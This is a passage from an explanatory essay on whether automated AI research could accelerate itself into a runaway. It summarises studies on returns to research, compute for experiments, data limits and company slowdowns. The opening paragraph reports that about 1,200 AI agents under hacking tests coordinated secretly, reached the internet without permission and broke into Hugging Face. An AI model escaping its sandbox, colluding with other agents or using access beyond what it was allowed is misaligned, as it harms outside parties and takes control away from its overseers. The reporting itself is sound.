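The speed of AI research also depends on what companies and governments permit. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the system in which its models trained, then brought it back with much stricter limits. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

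On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and imposed further restrictions. Over the following week, the number of chips working on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent. But OpenAI reports that researchers moved chips to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall, and that the total for this kind of work fell by only about 2 per cent. A pause meant to slow AI progress would therefore have to cover the chips as well as the model.

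OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary describes the responses in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted to slow down, but he and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that companies could manage the pace themselves. President Trump called the fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

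Anthropic has said that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks that stopping alone would mostly change which company is in front. Verification is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and because a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic also expects such coordination to change the figures in its own index, so if the AI-led share of research stops rising, we will need to know whether the agents reached their limits or the company held them back.

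## Calculations of whether automated AI research would run away

AI companies have been adding chips and researchers every year, and some of the recent speed-up in AI progress may last only as long as they keep doing so. But step 5 of the trend argument requires each round of improvement to make the next one faster even if companies add no more chips or researchers. Three studies from 2026 calculate whether that would happen. Their results range from feedback that is currently too weak for this to happen, to a singularity within six years.

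### The simplest loop

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model of automated AI research. In this model, AI does all the research on AI software, and the AI researchers never duplicate one another's work. The amount of compute (the computing power for training, running and experimenting with AI) stays fixed. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a given level of capability needs only half as much compute, so a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. These researchers then find still better algorithms.

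Each doubling of efficiency is harder than the last. With a return on research of r (the number of times a technology doubles when research effort doubles), the next doubling takes 2 to the power 1/r times as much work. Twice as many researchers share that work, so

$$\frac{\text{next doubling time}}{\text{last doubling time}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

If the first doubling takes 12 months, this gives:

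| r | Work for the next doubling | First four doublings (months) | All doublings done after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times as much | 12, 16, 22, 29 | never |
| 1 | twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | never |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times as much | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6 | about 58 months |

After three years, efficiency would be about 5 times its starting level if r is 0.7, 8 times if r is 1, and 18 times if r is 1.5. Epoch AI explains that we can in principle infer r from history. If algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them have grown, r is above 1.

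AI researchers would surely duplicate some work. Suppose that doubling their number raised their output by only 41 per cent, and that r were still 1.5 (the measured r already includes duplication among human researchers). The first three doublings would take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months, and all the doublings together would take 110 months instead of 58. Duplication on this scale would delay the runaway but not prevent it, because the threshold would still be an r of 1.

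The formula also assumes that each improvement helps the researchers immediately. If r were 1.5 and improvements took effect only once every three months, about the length of a large training run, efficiency would be about 300 times its starting level after five years and 14,000 times after six. Growth would keep getting faster, but with a minimum delay it would never become infinite.

In this loop, the number of AI researchers grows explosively, but none of them becomes more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls it a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent. A billion copies of a competent researcher would not themselves be a superintelligence, but they might well be able to build one.

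### Fifteen per cent more research per point

At present AI does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much research a more capable AI adds. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and find that AI progress accelerates without outside help if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return on research
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gains one point
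- the number of points AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent

They put the return on research at 1, meaning that 1 per cent more research input raises algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent, because both have roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For AI research to run away, each additional point must then increase research input by about 15 per cent, since 1 × 15.4 × 0.065 is about 1.

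This is the same threshold as in the simple loop. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point increases the amount of research by 15 per cent, those points roughly double it, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency if that takes twice as much work.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported producing four times as much with AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points works out at about 9 per cent per point. Doubling efficiency would then bring only about 50 per cent more research, so the next doubling would take about 35 per cent longer than the last, almost the same as in the simple loop with r at 0.7. If companies stopped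 adding chips and staff, AI progress would slow.

The 9 per cent is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. People's work is also only one of the inputs to research, so four times as much work from each person gives less than four times as much research. (The staff were describing Mythos Preview, too, rather than the model whose score appears in the calculation.)

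However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added far more than the early ones. If research productivity had risen from twice to four times its original level within the last 4 of the 16 points, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold, and the overall average would still be 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

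They also describe how to estimate the figure from company budgets. If a company spends its money sensibly, 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort in proportion to the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If that share is a fifth, research effort rises by 0.2 per cent. Some rather old estimates imply that one more point is equivalent to about 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. Even at the upper estimate, running AI would have to take up at least half the research budget for a point to add 15 per cent to research effort.

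Companies don't publish this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. If it were a tenth of the budget, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent, far less than the survey suggests. But the share may be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### More tasks and cheaper researchers

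In the simple loop, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

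In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that cannot fully replace one another. AI progress increases both the share of tasks that AI can do and the work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Progress accelerates by itself only if both rise fast enough.

If AI can do half of the tasks, then under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other, even infinitely efficient AI could raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI can do every task, but the company's chips can run only as many AI researchers as it has human ones, research output can at most double. Automating more tasks doesn't help much if the same few AI researchers have to do them all.

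Tadepalli compares each kind of progress with the growth of research staff. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1 above which progress would run away.

The share of tasks is harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a full list. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software rather than more compute. METR has also timed people on 96 tasks. Tadepalli uses the spread of work hours across short and long tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do. This gives a return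 of 3.45, well above the border.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges. Efficiency rose fast enough in 56 per cent of the simulations, and the share of tasks did in 85 per cent. Progress accelerated by itself only when both rose fast enough, which happened in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends partly on the choice of ranges. The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

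The model's most important omission is the compute needed for experiments. It includes compute only for running AI researchers, so a shortage of chips never delays their experiments. Tadepalli acknowledges this and describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute rather than a full account of compute.

The estimate of the share of tasks also depends on few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. On Tadepalli's curve, an AI that could do every task that takes people up to 16 hours would leave them only about 12 per cent of the work. That may be true of METR's tasks, but research projects can take months. If more of the work is in long tasks than the curve implies, AI will take it over more slowly.

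Other omissions could make the model too pessimistic. In the model, people always keep some of the tasks, so it can't represent full automation. It also treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only a more efficient researcher.

### Output that pays for more research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the rest of the economy in its model. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

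An example with invented numbers shows why links between sectors matter. Suppose that when software is 1 per cent better, software progress is 0.7 per cent faster, and the same is true of chips. By itself, each would slow down in percentage terms. Now suppose that 1 per cent better chips also make software progress 0.4 per cent faster, and 1 per cent better software does the same for chip progress. When both are 1 per cent better, each improves 1.1 per cent faster, so percentage growth speeds up in both. If better chips helped software but better software did not help chips, percentage growth in chips would keep slowing, and growth in software would eventually slow too.

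In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The 5 per cent is a modest assumption, but the full automation of software research is a very large one. Anthropic, for example, rated none of its AI research in August 2026 as free of human involvement. The six-year figure is therefore not a forecast of when a singularity will arrive.

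Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's estimate for the share of tasks gives this condition some support, but it comes from short tasks. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so the simulation is better evidence that growth could become very fast than that it would become infinite.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) had already linked output to research. It found that growth diverges to infinity once the automation of research, the automation of production and the returns to knowledge are together large enough. It also found that enough automation of production leads to explosive growth even without automated research.

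Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same feedback works inside a single company. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and a still better model. AI companies' revenues have been roughly tripling each year. But investors provide most of the money the companies spend, so for now this loop depends heavily on investors' expectations and could weaken before AI reaches any technical limit.

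### Why the answers differ

Cunningham and colleagues use a return on research of 1 and Tadepalli uses 1.07 for efficiency, so the two studies hardly disagree about how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their results differ mainly because they concern different times. The 15 per cent threshold applies to the feedback today, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's two conditions determine what happens in the long run, as AI takes over nearly all tasks, so the feedback could be too weak now and still become strong enough later.

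Both studies hold compute and the number of human researchers fixed, whereas Davidson and colleagues let output fund more research. This economic feedback makes an explosion easier to reach and is closer to what companies do, although they can write new software much faster than they can build new factories. Cunningham and colleagues left the feedback out of their estimate partly because of that difference in speed.

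Calculations that hold inputs fixed are a useful test of whether AI can drive its own progress, but they're a poor forecast of the next few years. Even if feedback is below the threshold, AI could still improve very quickly while companies triple their inputs every year. METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled is therefore compatible with the 9 per cent estimate.

Forecasters were more sceptical than the simulation results would suggest, although they were answering a different question. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent. These forecasts predate most of the figures companies have published about automating their research.

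### How fast are algorithms improving?

The results also depend on how one measures algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold improvement a year. If research inputs triple each year, as they assume, each estimate gives a different return on research and a different threshold:

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Return on research | Extra research needed per point |
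|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pretraining, models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

(Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.)

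With the highest estimate, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent from the staff survey already exceeds. AI's usefulness to researchers is the same in every row. The conclusion that the feedback is currently too weak therefore holds only if algorithms are improving by less than about sevenfold a year, or if the survey figure is as exaggerated as Cunningham and colleagues suspect.

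The return could also be lower than in the table, which assumes that research inputs only triple each year. If companies are running many more AI researchers, total inputs are growing faster than that, so the same progress took more research.

Tadepalli needs a different measure, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. The best estimate comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year, though plausible values range from 1.5-fold to almost 7-fold. Because this estimate covers only openly available models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates from training and gives it half the weight.

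One of those three is far lower than the rest. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of it came from innovations that help large models much more than small ones. Only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9 per cent a year, was independent of model size. At that rate, Tadepalli's return on efficiency would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07, and each doubling of efficiency would take hundreds of times as much work as the last.

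Algorithms may have improved so quickly only because companies kept training larger AI models, which is a serious problem for any calculation that assumes fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which the available training compute limits how useful a better algorithm can be. AI researchers could then invent algorithms a thousand times better, but the company would gain little until it had enough chips to use them.

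But companies had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with little compute while their supply of compute was growing so fast. An AI system that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would look for different algorithms, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. Historical data can't show how many such algorithms there are.

### Experiments need chips

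An automated AI researcher might propose a thousand changes to a training method in an hour, but testing them usually requires training models. In 2024, OpenAI used an estimated 90 per cent of its research compute for experiments and other work, and the rest for the final training runs of its released models.

How much a shortage of chips would slow automated research depends on whether more research labour can make up for fewer experiments. Better researchers can choose their tests more carefully, learn more from each, and stop the hopeless ones early. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how well labour and compute can replace each other. They looked at how AI companies' use of staff and compute responded to changes in their relative cost. If companies use much more compute in place of staff when compute becomes cheaper, one can replace the other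 fairly well.

Tadepalli reports that the answer depends completely on what counts as compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute, they found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, they found an elasticity of −0.10, effectively zero, which means that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

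The margins of error are small compared with the gap between these estimates, so more data of the same kind might not settle the matter. The compute used to train the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, while the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. A company whose chip supply grew at the slower rate would have far more compute each year but could run fewer full-size experiments. Whether compute is becoming more plentiful or scarcer therefore depends on which of these is measured.

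The elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute greatly affects whether AI research would run away. Suppose that researchers account for a third of research costs, roughly their share in one estimate, and that AI makes research labour a hundred times as plentiful while the compute for experiments stays fixed. Research output then rises about 20-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if it is zero.

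Whether companies need more compute for experiments as their models grow probably depends on the kind of research. A company can use a few chips to test a faster way of running a model, and the result will often hold for larger models. It can't do this with a change that helps only very large models, and most of the gains in Gundlach's data seem to have come from such changes. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether larger models require more compute for experiments.

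A shortage of compute could also appear gradually. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, it would reduce the extra research that each new point of capability brings. AI research might pass the 15 per cent threshold, accelerate for a while, and then fall back below the threshold once AI researchers spent most of their time waiting for results. Buying more chips would help, but spending on AI cannot keep multiplying every year, because the size of the economy would eventually limit it.

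### Running out of data

AI progress also depends on training data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress has been progress in data. Developers learned to filter out useless text before pretraining, then spent heavily on examples and exercises for the later stages of training. If he is right, finding better algorithms faster would not be enough to make AI capability run away.

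Some of these gains are hard to repeat. For example, a company can remove the worst text from its training data only once. It is easier to add exercises for the later stages of training, because AI can help design them and can check the answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Reliable answers are much harder to produce for exercises about whether a business plan will work or a patient will recover. A shortage of data would therefore probably slow AI down in some fields and hardly affect it in others.

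There is also evidence against a general shortage of data. Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues include both views without choosing between them. There are hardly any estimates of how much companies spend on data.

### Narrow acceleration and short spurts

Even if AI research did speed itself up, AI might not become more capable at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI that was extremely good at making training cheaper could keep the loop going while improving little at law, management or nursing.

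They think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, especially in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer. Mathematics and software might then advance very quickly while messier work changed slowly. This would satisfy step 5 for the technologies AI was improving, but the singularity thesis also claims that AI will far exceed human intelligence in general.

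The two could be connected in ways that are hard to predict. A narrow system optimizing only for its score might discover how to learn new skills from very few examples, which would help in almost every field. It might equally keep finding small savings in code that was already good.

AI is also likely to improve some parts of the training process more than others. Suppose that a training run uses half of its compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts total compute by 45 per cent, and making it 100 times as efficient cuts it by only 49.5 per cent. Overall efficiency can't double, however much that process improves, although the early gains would look like a dramatic acceleration.

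Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum speed, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until AI has used up the gains within its reach.

METR found a similar pattern on a small scale. It asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements much more cheaply than people could, but gained almost nothing more after a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' result suggests that running more of the same agents is a poor substitute for using better ones, but it came from a single run, and later models may not stop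 at the same point.

### What companies could measure

Better data on efficiency would do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether AI research runs away. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress ran away, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Companies could publish how much compute they used to train each model since 2024, and test new algorithms on models of several sizes to show whether efficiency gains depend on ever larger training runs.

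A company could test whether experiments are the bottleneck by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI researchers instead of people. An even cheaper method would be for companies to ask their managers how much more progress the company would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. If extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra compute, automating their work will not lead to a runaway process on a fixed number of chips.

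Testing the 15 per cent threshold would require a different experiment, in which some researchers work with a new model and others with its predecessor. This would measure the gain from each point of capability directly, instead of spreading a fourfold gain reported in a survey over 16 points. To help test Tadepalli's other condition, the companies could publish the tasks that make up AI research and how long each takes. Anthropic has already sorted its work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but has released only the totals.

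All these measurements would have to be repeated with each new generation of models, because a gain of 20 per cent per point would mean something different if it had been rising for two years than if it had fallen from 30 per cent the year before.
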